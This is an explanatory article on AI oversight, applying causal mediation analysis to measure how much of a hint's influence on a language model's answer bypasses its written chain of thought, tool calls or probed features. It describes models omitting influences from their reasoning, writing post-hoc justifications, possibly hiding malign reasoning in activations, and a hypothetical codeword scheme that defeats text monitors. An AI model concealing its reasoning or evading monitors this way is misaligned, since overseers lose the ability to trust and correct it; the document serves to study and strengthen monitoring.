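# Measuring how much of a model's behavior bypasses the channels overseers watch

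## What does it mean for behavior to bypass a monitored channel?

Developers, independent evaluators and government institutes oversee advanced AI systems largely by reading records of what those systems do. A monitored channel is a part of a system's activity that overseers record and read, such as the reasoning it writes before it answers, the commands it sends to other software, or a few internal signals whose meaning researchers have worked out. None of these channels contains everything that determines the system's behavior. An influence bypasses a channel when it affects behavior by some route other than the channel's content. The behavior would then have changed even if the channel's content had stayed the same as it would have been without the influence.

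### Tokens, activations and tool calls

These systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred runs. In each run, the network passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and nearly all of the work happens in them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes and calls the strategies encoded in those computations "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

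A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Developers now train models to produce it at length because it improves performance on hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains how this text serves as a form of memory in the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading systems. Information in a Transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it on the next run. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, although a short computation does not have to.

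An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act. The model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format, such as the name of a search function followed by a query. The software executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

A monitor, often another language model, reads some of this material and flags what looks suspicious, so that a person or a program can block the action or examine it further. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. Companies, third parties and governments already use such monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from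 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

### What each channel leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer affected DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model with publicly available weights. The model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about Pope Urban II's remarks on Jerusalem, but switched to a wrong option when the prompt said that a "Stanford professor" endorsed it. Across 398 questions with an expert's endorsement of a wrong option, the model chose that option 112 times, and in 48 of those cases it had answered correctly without the endorsement.

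The written reasoning leaves out anything the network computes but doesn't write down. In the example, the model might write a few sentences on medieval trade, conclude that B is right and never mention the professor. Overseers may also see less than the full text, so how much behavior bypasses the channel depends partly on which text they count as the channel. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation a user sees, and note that a summary can drop the hedging and backtracking a monitor would need. In tests with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a monitor reading only the user-visible answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text.

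Tool calls record what an agent did but contain little about why. If the model in the example had a search tool and a form for submitting answers, the note might lead it to search for evidence in favor of B. But the model might also submit B straight away, and the log would then look the same as if it had good grounds for B. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions, as one would expect if the grounds for an action seldom appear in the action.

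The last channel is the set of labeled features inside the network. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations to which researchers have given a human-readable meaning, and overseers can read it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. Behavior bypasses this channel when it depends on activity that nobody has labeled. Overseers might watch a feature for appeals to authority while the professor's note acts through some other direction, or through slight shifts in a great many directions. In seven tests, Li and colleagues copied activations from runs without the endorsement into runs with it, but found no compact site that controlled the switch. These results don't show whether no such site exists or the methods were too weak to find it.

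### Two paths from the note to the answer

A causal graph defines bypass more exactly. Its three nodes are the note, the written reasoning and the answer. One arrow runs from the note to the reasoning, since the note can change what the model writes. Another runs from the reasoning to the answer, since the model reads its own text before answering. These two arrows form the path through the channel. A third arrow runs directly from the note to the answer, forming the path around the channel. Both paths can affect the same answer. The bypass share is the fraction of the note's total effect that takes the path around the channel.

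The third arrow is there by construction. In slightly simplified notation, *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the probability that a model produces a chain of thought C and an answer A from a prompt P as

p(C, A | P) = p(C | P) × p(A | P, C)

The note is part of P, and P appears in both factors. If the second factor were p(A | C), the prompt could affect the answer only through the reasoning. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) calls that arrangement a causal chain and treats it as the ideal. It also describes a "common cause" arrangement, in which the prompt drives both the reasoning and the answer but the reasoning has no effect on the answer, and a "full connection", in which the prompt drives both and the reasoning also affects the answer. A language model's architecture provides the full connection by default. Experiments are needed to measure how strong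 each influence is in a given case.

Restricting attention is one way to try to stop a model from bypassing its written reasoning. Attention lets the model draw on the activations it computed at earlier tokens while it produces a new one. *CASE* (2026) describes a block that prevents the answer tokens from attending directly to the instruction, so the model has to work from its reasoning. But the block does not remove information about the instruction that the model has already stored in its activations at the reasoning tokens. While the model writes about medieval trade, its activations at those words can also carry the fact that a professor favors B. The answer can draw on that fact, and someone who reads only the text would not see it.

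The same graph serves for the other channels, with the tool calls or the watched features as the middle point.

### Passing through, being readable, being true

People who discuss oversight often conflate three questions: whether the influence passes through the channel, whether a reader can recover it from the channel, and whether the account in the channel is true. The professor's note shows that the answer to any one of these can be no while the answers to the other two are yes.

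Suppose the prompt includes a note saying that a professor favors B. The model writes that it will go along with the professor's preference, then answers B. An experimenter replaces this reasoning with reasoning from a run without the note, and the model still answers B because the note is still in the prompt. The note's influence bypassed the written reasoning, even though the reasoning described it correctly. A monitor would catch this case, but the answer didn't depend on the admission, so further training could remove the admission without changing the answer. Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between a model's *propensity* to think out loud and the *necessity* of doing so, and regard monitoring that relies on propensity as less robust.

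In another run, the note leads the model to consider the evidence for B first. The model writes down several accurate points in B's favor, never reaches the case for A, and bases its answer on those points. Replacing this text with reasoning from a run without the note changes the answer back to A. The note therefore influenced the answer through the text, and each written step played the part it appears to play, but the text never mentions a professor. Some researchers would call the account unfaithful for this omission. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that, arguing that this criticism assumes a network's computation can be neatly described as a series of steps. On that view, the account is incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being false.

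Readers can also misjudge what they are shown. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's security analysis of it and the reference answer. The analysis claimed that null characters embedded in a string would cause a buffer overflow. The jury unanimously accepted this, although the claimed mechanism cannot work because the functions in question all stop at the same null character. Making the analysis more faithful would not have helped, because the jury already had the information it needed to reject the claim.

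In the last case, only truth fails. The model settles on B because of the professor's note, then writes an argument that eliminates A, C and D, and takes its final answer from that text. It has to use an obviously wrong date to eliminate A. A reader who can see the prompt notices the wrong date and the note, and correctly concludes that the note led the model to B. The note's influence passed through the reasoning and the reader recovered it, but the text falsely presents B as the result of elimination. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes an arithmetic case of this kind, in which Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps that would lead to it.

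Published experiments often answer one of these questions and leave the others open. In Li and colleagues' study of expert endorsements, a monitor with access to the correct answer correctly sorted all 22 test cases into changed and unchanged answers, but a rule that used only the model's final answer did just as well. The reasoning mentioned the endorsement in 73% of cases, which does not establish that it accurately described the endorsement's effect. Li and colleagues list the final answer's dependence on the reasoning as an assumption, because they had not tested it by editing or truncating the text. That link is half of the path through the channel, so the study leaves the bypass share unknown.

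The confusion is common. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way of making a model interpretable. The confusion is also harmful, because the remedies differ. A better monitor helps when the influence is in the text and the reader missed it, but not when the influence left no trace there.

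### Bypass without concealment

Behavior can bypass a monitored channel without the model trying to hide anything. Written text is a tiny part of what the network computes, and most influences on any answer go unwritten, including harmless ones such as the grammar of the question. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, remark that stating every influence in full would amount to "transcribing the entire forward pass" (one run of the network). They ask only that the text name the key factors. An earlier METR piece, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, suggests thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a narrative of how the model reasons, and nobody expects a scratchpad to list everything its user took into account.

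A model's written reasoning can omit important factors behind an answer even when the model needed that reasoning to reach it. Bürger and colleagues gave models a difficult medical diagnosis task and looked at correct answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned these influences. They describe two ways this can happen, using a patient's age as an example. The model may need text to convert laboratory values into familiar units and then take age into account in a single run at the end, which is bypass. Or age may subtly bias the conversion and everything after it, so that its influence passes through the text without being stated there. Counting mentions cannot distinguish these two cases, and neither implies a motive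 for the omission.

A model could also conceal its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can look benign while the malign reasoning takes place in activations. An overseer who reads only the text could not distinguish this case from an ordinary one.

### Why overseers need to know

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Agents now browse the internet, write and run code, and help develop other AI systems, and the primer says organizations may use them in settings such as critical national infrastructure and financial services. It also describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly. Developers still rely on these techniques. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought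 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as central to the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models improve.

A 2025 position paper, signed by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, framed this discussion. In it, Korbak and colleagues hope that monitors can catch the most dangerous acts if those acts need long planning and models have to use text as working memory for that planning, since people can read the text by default. They caution that only some of the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text, and the incriminating part may not. They add that some harmful acts may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Deciding to defer to a professor's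 note also takes very little reasoning.

The paper also describes the opportunity to monitor chains of thought as fragile. Heavier training on outcomes alone could make the text drift away from legible English. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could weaken its connection to the answer, and new architectures could let models carry out long reasoning in activations, with no text at all. The paper therefore asks developers to evaluate monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy it. One causal evaluation it suggests is to change a chain of thought and see whether the final output changes. If the output rarely changes, the text may play little part in computing it.

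## How do direct and indirect effects define the share that bypasses a channel?

Changing a chain of thought and watching the answer shows whether the text affects it, but not how much of a particular influence, such as the professor's note, reaches the answer through the text. Epidemiologists had already faced this problem, because a habit or a drug can affect health by several routes at once. Their definitions of direct and indirect effects apply to models almost unchanged.

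*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of the statistician's work, uses a trial of an anti-smoking program to explain the problem. People in the program have fewer heart attacks, and they also develop high blood pressure less often. Some of the benefit may therefore come through lower blood pressure, and the researchers want to know what fraction does not. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), Robins and Sander Greenland defined what they called the pure direct effect. In this trial, it is the difference between what would happen to people if they went on smoking and what would happen if they quit but their blood pressure stayed at the level it would have had if they had gone on smoking. The computer scientist Judea Pearl adopted the definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), renamed it the natural direct effect,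 and worked out when it can be estimated from data.

### Four effects and an example

In the language-model version, the cause is a hint, such as the professor's note, that an experimenter adds to a prompt to push the model toward a particular answer. X is 0 for the plain prompt and 1 for the prompt with the hint. M(0) is the reasoning the model writes after the plain prompt, and M(1) is the reasoning it writes after the hinted prompt. The outcome Y(x, m), for prompt x and reasoning m, is 1 if the model gives the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. E means the average over questions and repeated runs, so E[Y] is the probability of the hinted answer.

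The prompt and the reasoning don't have to match. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome when the model sees the hint but answers from the reasoning it wrote without the hint. Statisticians call quantities of this kind potential outcomes, and four effects can be written with them:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
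- Controlled direct effect: CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

To measure the total effect, the experimenter adds the hint and lets the model write its reasoning. For the natural direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the reasoning from the plain prompt. For the natural indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the plain prompt but replaces the reasoning with what the model would have written with the hint. The controlled direct effect compares the two prompts with the reasoning fixed to the same chosen text m.

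Pearl points out that American courts use something very close to the natural direct effect in discrimination cases. The test in one ruling is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". The employee's qualifications correspond to the reasoning here.

Suppose an experimenter runs all four combinations of prompt and reasoning and finds these probabilities of the hinted answer:

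| | Plain reasoning, M(0) | Hinted reasoning, M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, X = 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Hinted prompt, X = 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The natural direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the natural indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. So the hint has a substantial effect by each path, but a larger one through the text.

In *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), Paul, West and colleagues made early use of this design. They changed the question, for example from whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan to whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune, and paired each question with the reasoning written for the other. Results vary widely between models and tasks. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found near-total bypass on almost all its questions about common misconceptions, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that a hint can influence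 the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

### Holding the reasoning at one chosen text

The controlled and natural direct effects are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. But if a doctor gives the patient aspirin regardless, the drug helps, so its controlled direct effect at that dose of aspirin is positive.

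A common controlled experiment on a language model leaves the reasoning empty. Suppose that without reasoning, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.12 after the plain prompt and 0.52 after the hinted one. The controlled direct effect with empty reasoning is then 0.40, well above the natural direct effect of 0.25, apparently because the model's ordinary reasoning weakens the hint's direct effect. Dividing 0.40 by the total effect would give 57%, a poor estimate of the bypass share because it describes a system that answers without reasoning, while the overseers are watching one that reasons.

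The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele found a way to fit all these numbers into one sum. As *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets it out, the total effect has four components, which in this example are

0.70 = 0.40 − 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.40

The first 0.40 is the controlled direct effect at the empty text. The −0.15 is the reference interaction, the change in the hint's direct effect when the model's plain reasoning replaces the empty text. The 0.05 is the mediated interaction, the further change when hinted reasoning replaces plain reasoning. The last 0.40 is the natural indirect effect. A different reference text would change the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction, but not their sum of 0.25, which is the natural direct effect.

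Pearl (2014) explains in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that the indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding a variable constant can block the path through that variable but can't block the direct path. Paul and colleagues do report a "controlled indirect effect" for their smaller models, which they gave reasoning written by GPT-4. That figure measures how far a model follows another model's text, not how much of a hint's influence the model's own reasoning transmits.

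### Why there are two bypass shares

In the example, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.65, and the total effect is 0.70. The missing 0.05 is the mediated interaction:

0.80 − 0.50 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.05

The hint raises the probability by 0.25 with plain reasoning (from 0.10 to 0.35) and by 0.30 with hinted reasoning (from 0.50 to 0.80). The extra 0.05 appears only when the hint and the hinted reasoning are both present, so it can't be attributed to either path alone.

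Older methods missed this because they assumed linear relationships, in which an influence always adds the same amount regardless of other factors. In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, and the controlled and natural direct effects are equal. Pearl proved that, even without linearity, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. For the reverse change, the experimenter starts with the hinted prompt and hinted reasoning, where the probability is 0.80, and puts the plain reasoning back. The probability falls to 0.35, an effect of −0.45, so the total effect is 0.25 − (−0.45) = 0.70.

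The bypass share therefore has two versions. One is NDE/TE, which is 0.25/0.70, or 36%, and counts the interaction as part of the channel's effect. The other is 1 − NIE/TE, which is 0.30/0.70, or 43%, and counts the interaction as bypass. In his 2014 article, Pearl describes TE − NDE as the part of the effect "owed to mediation" and NIE as the part that mediation explains. In this example, the part owed to the reasoning is 0.45, since that much of the response disappears if the hint can't change the reasoning, and the part explained by the reasoning is 0.40, since that much appears when only the reasoning changes.

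Both versions are legitimate because they answer different practical questions. An engineer might want to know how much of the hint's influence would remain if its path into the reasoning were closed, perhaps by having the model reason from a copy of the prompt without the hint. That share is 36%. An overseer reading transcripts sees M(1), the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present. With that text held fixed, removing the hint from the prompt lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, and this drop of 0.30 is the influence that does not pass through the text the overseer reads.

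A cautious overseer would report 43%. If the interaction were negative, NDE/TE would be the larger figure, so it is generally safer to publish both and rely on the higher one. The 43% may be too high, because measuring the 0.50 requires putting hinted reasoning after a plain prompt. If that reasoning cites a professor the prompt never mentions, the model may discount it, which would lower the measured natural indirect effect and raise the bypass share. For oversight, though, overestimating the bypass share is better than underestimating it.

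The gap between the two versions can be much wider than seven points. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then combines with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. A hint could act like this if it told the model to write a codeword in its reasoning and to choose B whenever it had written that word. Suppose the probability of B is 0.85 with both the hint and the codeword, and 0.05 in the other three combinations. NDE/TE is then 0%, while 1 − NIE/TE is 100%. Reporting only the 0% would imply that overseers can rely on the channel, even though its text means nothing to a reader who hasn't seen the hint.

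The share also depends on the scale of measurement. Researchers often use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of the probability p. On that scale the four probabilities become −2.20, −0.62, 0 and 1.39, the interaction turns negative, and NDE/TE becomes 44% while 1 − NIE/TE becomes 39%. The order of the two versions has reversed, although the model's behavior is the same. Probabilities are the natural choice for an overseer who cares how often the model gives a bad answer. Shares computed on different scales are not comparable.

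### When the two paths pull in opposite directions

The word "share" suggests a number between zero and one, but the ratio stays in that range only if the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. Pearl takes a standard counterexample from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause thrombosis. The pill could therefore be dangerous in itself and still have little effect on the total number of cases.

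Similarly, the share can exceed 100% if a hint attracts the model directly but also leads it to check the suggested option and find fault with it. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.30 with the plain prompt and plain reasoning, 0.70 with the hinted prompt and plain reasoning, 0.10 with the plain prompt and hinted reasoning, and 0.40 with the hinted prompt and hinted reasoning. The natural direct effect is 0.40, the natural indirect effect is −0.20, and the total effect is only 0.10. NDE/TE is then 400%, and 1 − NIE/TE is 300%.

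NDE/TE is unstable because a modest change in one measurement can change it greatly. Suppose the model's checking were slightly more persuasive, so that the probability with the hinted prompt and hinted reasoning was 0.20 instead of 0.40. The direct and indirect effects would stay the same, but the total effect would become −0.10 and NDE/TE would become −400%. If the probability were 0.30, the total effect would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

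In such cases overseers should report the effects themselves. A natural direct effect of 0.40 means that the hint would raise the chance of the hinted answer by 40 percentage points if the model's reasoning didn't counteract it, which is useful to know whatever the total effect is. A test that first discards every hint with no visible effect on the answers will miss some of the strongest bypass, because a large direct effect can be canceled by an equally large correction in the text, and that correction might not survive further training.

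### A share of the average is not a share of the cases

It is tempting to read a bypass share of 36% as meaning that 36% of the changed answers bypassed the reasoning. The averages don't support that reading. Take two sets of 100 questions and, for simplicity, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. The table counts the questions according to what it takes for the model to give the hinted answer:

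| When the model gives the hinted answer | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 10 |
| Whenever the hint is in the prompt | 25 | 0 |
| Whenever the hinted reasoning is in place | 40 | 35 |
| With either the hint or the hinted reasoning | 0 | 5 |
| Only with both | 5 | 30 |
| Only with the hint and plain reasoning | 0 | 20 |
| Never | 20 | 0 |

Both sets produce the original four probabilities, 0.10, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80, and in both the hint changes 70 answers. When the experimenter puts the plain reasoning back, 25 of those 70 answers (36%) stay changed in set A, but only 5 (7%) do in set B. The rest of set B's direct effect comes from 20 questions on which the hint changes the answer when combined with the plain reasoning but not when combined with the hinted reasoning, so the hint never changed those answers in normal use.

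In *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (2004), Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman classify people by response type in the same way and note that, without restrictions on which types exist, the average direct effect need not be a subset of the total effect. For a language model, the direct effect could be read as part of the total effect if the two paths never worked against each other on any question. An experimenter can check this by looking at all four combinations for each question, but readers can't check it from a report that gives only averages.

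An investigator with one bad transcript has the narrower question of whether the influence bypassed the reasoning in that case. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (2024) defines a probability for this. It takes cases in which the outcome occurred and would not have occurred without the cause, then sorts them by what would have happened if the cause had been present but the mediator had kept the value it has without the cause. If the outcome would still have occurred, the direct path was responsible. For a hinted answer drawn at random from the 80 in each set, the probability of direct causation is 31% in set A and 6% in set B.

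A single average can also combine groups that behave differently. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (2024) gives a numerical example in which the direct influence was greater than the indirect influence at one value of a background variable and about equal to it at another. For a language model, the background variable might be question difficulty, with the average covering both easy questions that need no written work and hard ones that do.

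### Why natural effects are hard to measure in people

Robins and Greenland showed that if researchers randomize only the cause, they need special assumptions to separate direct from indirect effects. This is true even in a crossover trial, where each participant spends one period with the treatment and another without it. According to Pearl's 2014 article, the result led researchers to abandon natural effects for nine years.

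Y(1, M(0)) is hard to observe because a doctor would have to treat a patient while holding the patient's aspirin intake at what it would have been without treatment. The only sure way to learn that intake is to leave the patient untreated, and the doctor cannot then "rerun history", as Pearl puts it, to treat the same patient instead.

Researchers make up for this by assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both the cause and the outcome, both the cause and the mediator, or both the mediator and the outcome. Randomizing the cause ensures the first two assumptions hold, but not the third. In Pearl's example, an educational program leads students to do more homework, which raises their exam scores. Suppose a researcher compares students who did the same amount of homework with and without the program. Those who did it without the program are probably keener or abler than those who needed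 the program to do as much, so the comparison mixes these differences with the program's direct effect. Statistical adjustment for the mediator, which Robins and Greenland describe as the most common way of estimating direct effects, has the same bias.

The most criticized assumption behind the usual formulas is that a person's outcome under treatment at a given level of the mediator, Y(1, m), is statistically independent of the level the mediator would have had without treatment, M(0). Statisticians call this a cross-world independence because Y(1, m) is defined with treatment and M(0) without it. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* stresses that no randomized experiment could test this assumption, even in principle, since nobody can observe both quantities in one person.

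Nearly all of these problems disappear with a language model because an experimenter can rerun it. The experimenter gives the model the plain prompt, saves the reasoning, pastes it after the hinted prompt and lets the model answer. This lets the experimenter observe Y(1, M(0)) directly. Nothing carries over between runs, provided the weights stay the same and the software keeps no memory between sessions. The question's difficulty, which corresponds to the student's ability, is the same in all four combinations of prompt and reasoning because the question is the same. The independence assumption holds by construction, since the software draws new random numbers for the answer after the reasoning text is fixed.

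Only people who can run the model themselves and supply its reasoning have this advantage; an analyst with only logs does not. If the analyst sorts past transcripts by whether the reasoning mentions a hint and then compares the answers, they are adjusting for the mediator, just as the researcher with the students did. That comparison can mislead, because the questions on which the model mentions the hint may well be the ones it was least sure about to begin with.

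### When the model's reasoning is random

Software picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning each time. Without the hint, the model could have written many different texts, some more probable than others, so M(0) needs a more careful interpretation than "the text the model would have written".

Interventional effects supply one. The experimenter draws a text at random from those the model writes after the plain prompt and uses the same draw with both prompts. If G(0) is a random draw of this kind and G(1) is a draw from the texts written after the hinted prompt, then

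- Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]
- Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(0, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti developed this approach in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012). Their general version lets the researcher draw the mediator from any chosen distribution. The natural direct effect is the special case that uses the distribution the mediator would have without the cause, but it is defined only if the causal graph meets an extra condition. The approach defines effects in terms of an experiment that someone could carry out, without referring to what a particular individual would have done under different conditions.

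The calculation is a weighted average. Suppose that after the plain prompt the model writes careful reasoning 80% of the time and hasty reasoning 20% of the time. With a careful text in place, adding the hint raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.05 to 0.25. With a hasty text, it raises it from 0.30 to 0.75. These increases, 0.20 and 0.45, are controlled direct effects, one for each kind of text, and their weighted average is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.25. Pearl derived the same formula for the natural direct effect in simple causal graphs:

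NDE = Σₘ [E(Y | X = 1, m) − E(Y | X = 0, m)] × P(m | X = 0)

Here Σₘ is a sum over all possible reasoning texts, and P(m | X = 0) is the probability that the model writes text m after the plain prompt. The natural and interventional effects are equal for a model that reads its whole reasoning before it answers, so using the older name for the newer procedure doesn't affect the result.

The draws have to come from the same question, because reasoning borrowed from another question would change the subject as well as remove the hint's influence. One draw per question gives an unbiased average over many questions but a noisy estimate for any one of them, since a single draw could easily miss the less common hasty reasoning, where the hint has a larger effect.

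Randomness also limits what anyone can conclude about an individual transcript. The counts for sets A and B depend on the model having fixed answers. An experimenter could fix a sampled model's answers by reusing the same random numbers in all four combinations, but there are many ways to match random numbers to tokens. These can give different counts of changed answers with identical averages, and no experiment can determine which count is right.

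### What the activations at the reasoning tokens carry

Pasting in reasoning replaces only the text. When plain reasoning follows a hinted prompt, the activations at the pasted words can still carry the hint's influence to the answer, as they can when the model writes the words itself.

The natural direct effect counts this influence as bypass, which is correct for overseers who read text, since they would see the same words either way. An experimenter could instead copy over the activations at the reasoning tokens along with the text. Suppose this lowers the probability with the hinted prompt and plain reasoning from 0.35 to 0.20. The direct effect then falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and NDE/TE from 36% to 14%. The 14% is valid for a channel that includes both the text and all the activations behind it, but nobody can read that channel. It would make the written reasoning look far more complete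 than it is to someone who reads only the text. A bypass share is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter states exactly what was held fixed.

These activations are also the kind of variable that causes serious problems in human studies. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, researchers can't identify natural effects if the cause changes a third variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. The activations at an early word of the reasoning fit this description because the hint changes them, they influence which words come next, and the network also uses them when it answers.

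They cause less of a problem in a language model because they add no randomness of their own. Apart from small numerical errors, the prompt and the words so far determine every activation. Randomness enters only when the software picks a token, and the text records each pick. Once the experimenter has set the prompt and the complete reasoning, nothing hidden links the text the model would have written to the answer it goes on to give.

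That argument holds only if overseers see the complete text. If a provider shows them only a summary, the raw reasoning becomes a hidden variable that the hint changes and that affects both the summary and the answer. Swapping summaries doesn't solve this, because the model never reads them. The answer would not change, so the indirect effect would be zero and the bypass share would be 100%, even if the summary reported the hint's influence perfectly. It makes more sense to estimate the bypass share of the raw reasoning and then measure how much of that reasoning the summary preserves. Agents raise a similar problem, because a hint can change what an early tool call returns, and that result then affects both the later reasoning and the final action.

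## How much of a hint's influence on an answer passes through the written reasoning?

The share of a hint's influence that passes through the written reasoning varies with the model, the task and the form of the hint. The most consistent finding is that written reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. Researchers have shown this mainly by swapping reasoning between prompts, and small changes in how they do the swap affect what the result means.

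### Running the swap

The experimenter first saves the model's reasoning and answer on the plain prompt, then adds a hint that favors a different answer and saves the new reasoning. Pairing each prompt with each reasoning text gives the four combinations. For each pair, the experimenter inserts the text where the model normally reasons and ends the reasoning section, so that the model has to answer. The experimenter then reads the probability of the hinted answer directly from the network's output instead of sampling hundreds of answers.

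Formatting can distort this measurement. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), the experimenters had models write reasoning from one set of documents and answer from another. When they left the reasoning empty, the model reasoned again before answering. When they used a placeholder instead, up to 15.1% of answers on one dataset ran past 120 characters, and the scoring counted all of those as wrong. Some of the apparent drop in accuracy from removing the reasoning was therefore due to answer length.

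*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates the two paths with attention masks instead of a swap. The masks stop the answer from drawing on the prompt or on the reasoning. Masking the prompt hides the question along with the hint, so it measures how much the answer depends on the whole prompt. That dependence may be large even when the hint has no direct effect.

### Early results from ChatGPT and GPT-4

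The first mediation figures for reasoning chains are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from models that developers have long since replaced. Paul and colleagues examined twelve models in 2024 and estimated natural effects for the two largest. They used GPT-4 to write altered versions of each question, removed the poor ones by hand, and measured the effects in percentage points of accuracy lost:

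| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (StrategyQA) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On the math problems, ChatGPT's score fell 56 points when it was given reasoning from the altered question, but only one point when the question was altered and the original reasoning was kept. ChatGPT was evidently taking its answer from the written reasoning. GPT-4 relied on the reasoning much less, perhaps because it could solve more of these problems without it. Paul and colleagues noticed that on some tasks the indirect effect shrank as models became more capable.

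However, these numbers provide little evidence about hints, because replacing Vulcan with Neptune changes the correct answer, while a hint such as a professor's note does not. A model that ignores reasoning about the wrong god is behaving sensibly, so its large direct effect should not worry an overseer.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava (December 2025) applied the swap to hints that changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They began with three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA supplied school science questions, and StrategyQA supplied yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The models always picked the most probable token, so a given prompt always produced the same text.

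The hint took three forms. The professor hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favored an answer. The metadata hint gave the answer in XML, a format that software uses to label data. The black-squares hint consisted of four solved examples with black squares beside the correct options, followed by the real question with the same mark beside the suggested option.

Under the professor hint, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect on the hinted answer was entirely above zero for every small model on every dataset. The intervals were computed from 10,000 random resamples of the data. So the text carried part of the hint's influence even though it never mentioned the hint. In two examples, the hinted reasoning included a step that a reader might object to. In one, it treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that nothing must obstruct. In the other, it reached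 the hinted answer without considering glaciers and grasslands, which the model's unhinted reasoning had considered.

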